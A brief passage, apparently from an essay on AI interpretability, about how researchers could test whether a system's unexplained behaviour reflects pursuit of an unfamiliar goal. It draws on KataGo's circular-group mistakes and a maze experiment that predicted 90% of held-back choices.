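A large remainder of unexplained behaviour wouldn't prove that a goal was unfamiliar. For example, "it wants to win" fails to predict KataGo's mistakes with circular groups, even though those are errors about how to win. Researchers would have to check whether the unexplained behaviour looked like the pursuit of something. If it did, the system should keep bringing about the same kind of outcome when they put obstacles in its way, and the behaviour should persist when they give it more time to think. They could then show people examples of those outcomes and see whether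 anyone learned to predict new ones.

Brown and Young's maze experiment has part of what such a record needs, since they tested their object scores on choices they had held back. But we can't tell from the 90% success rate alone whether the other 10% was chance or something about the objects that a single score can't capture.
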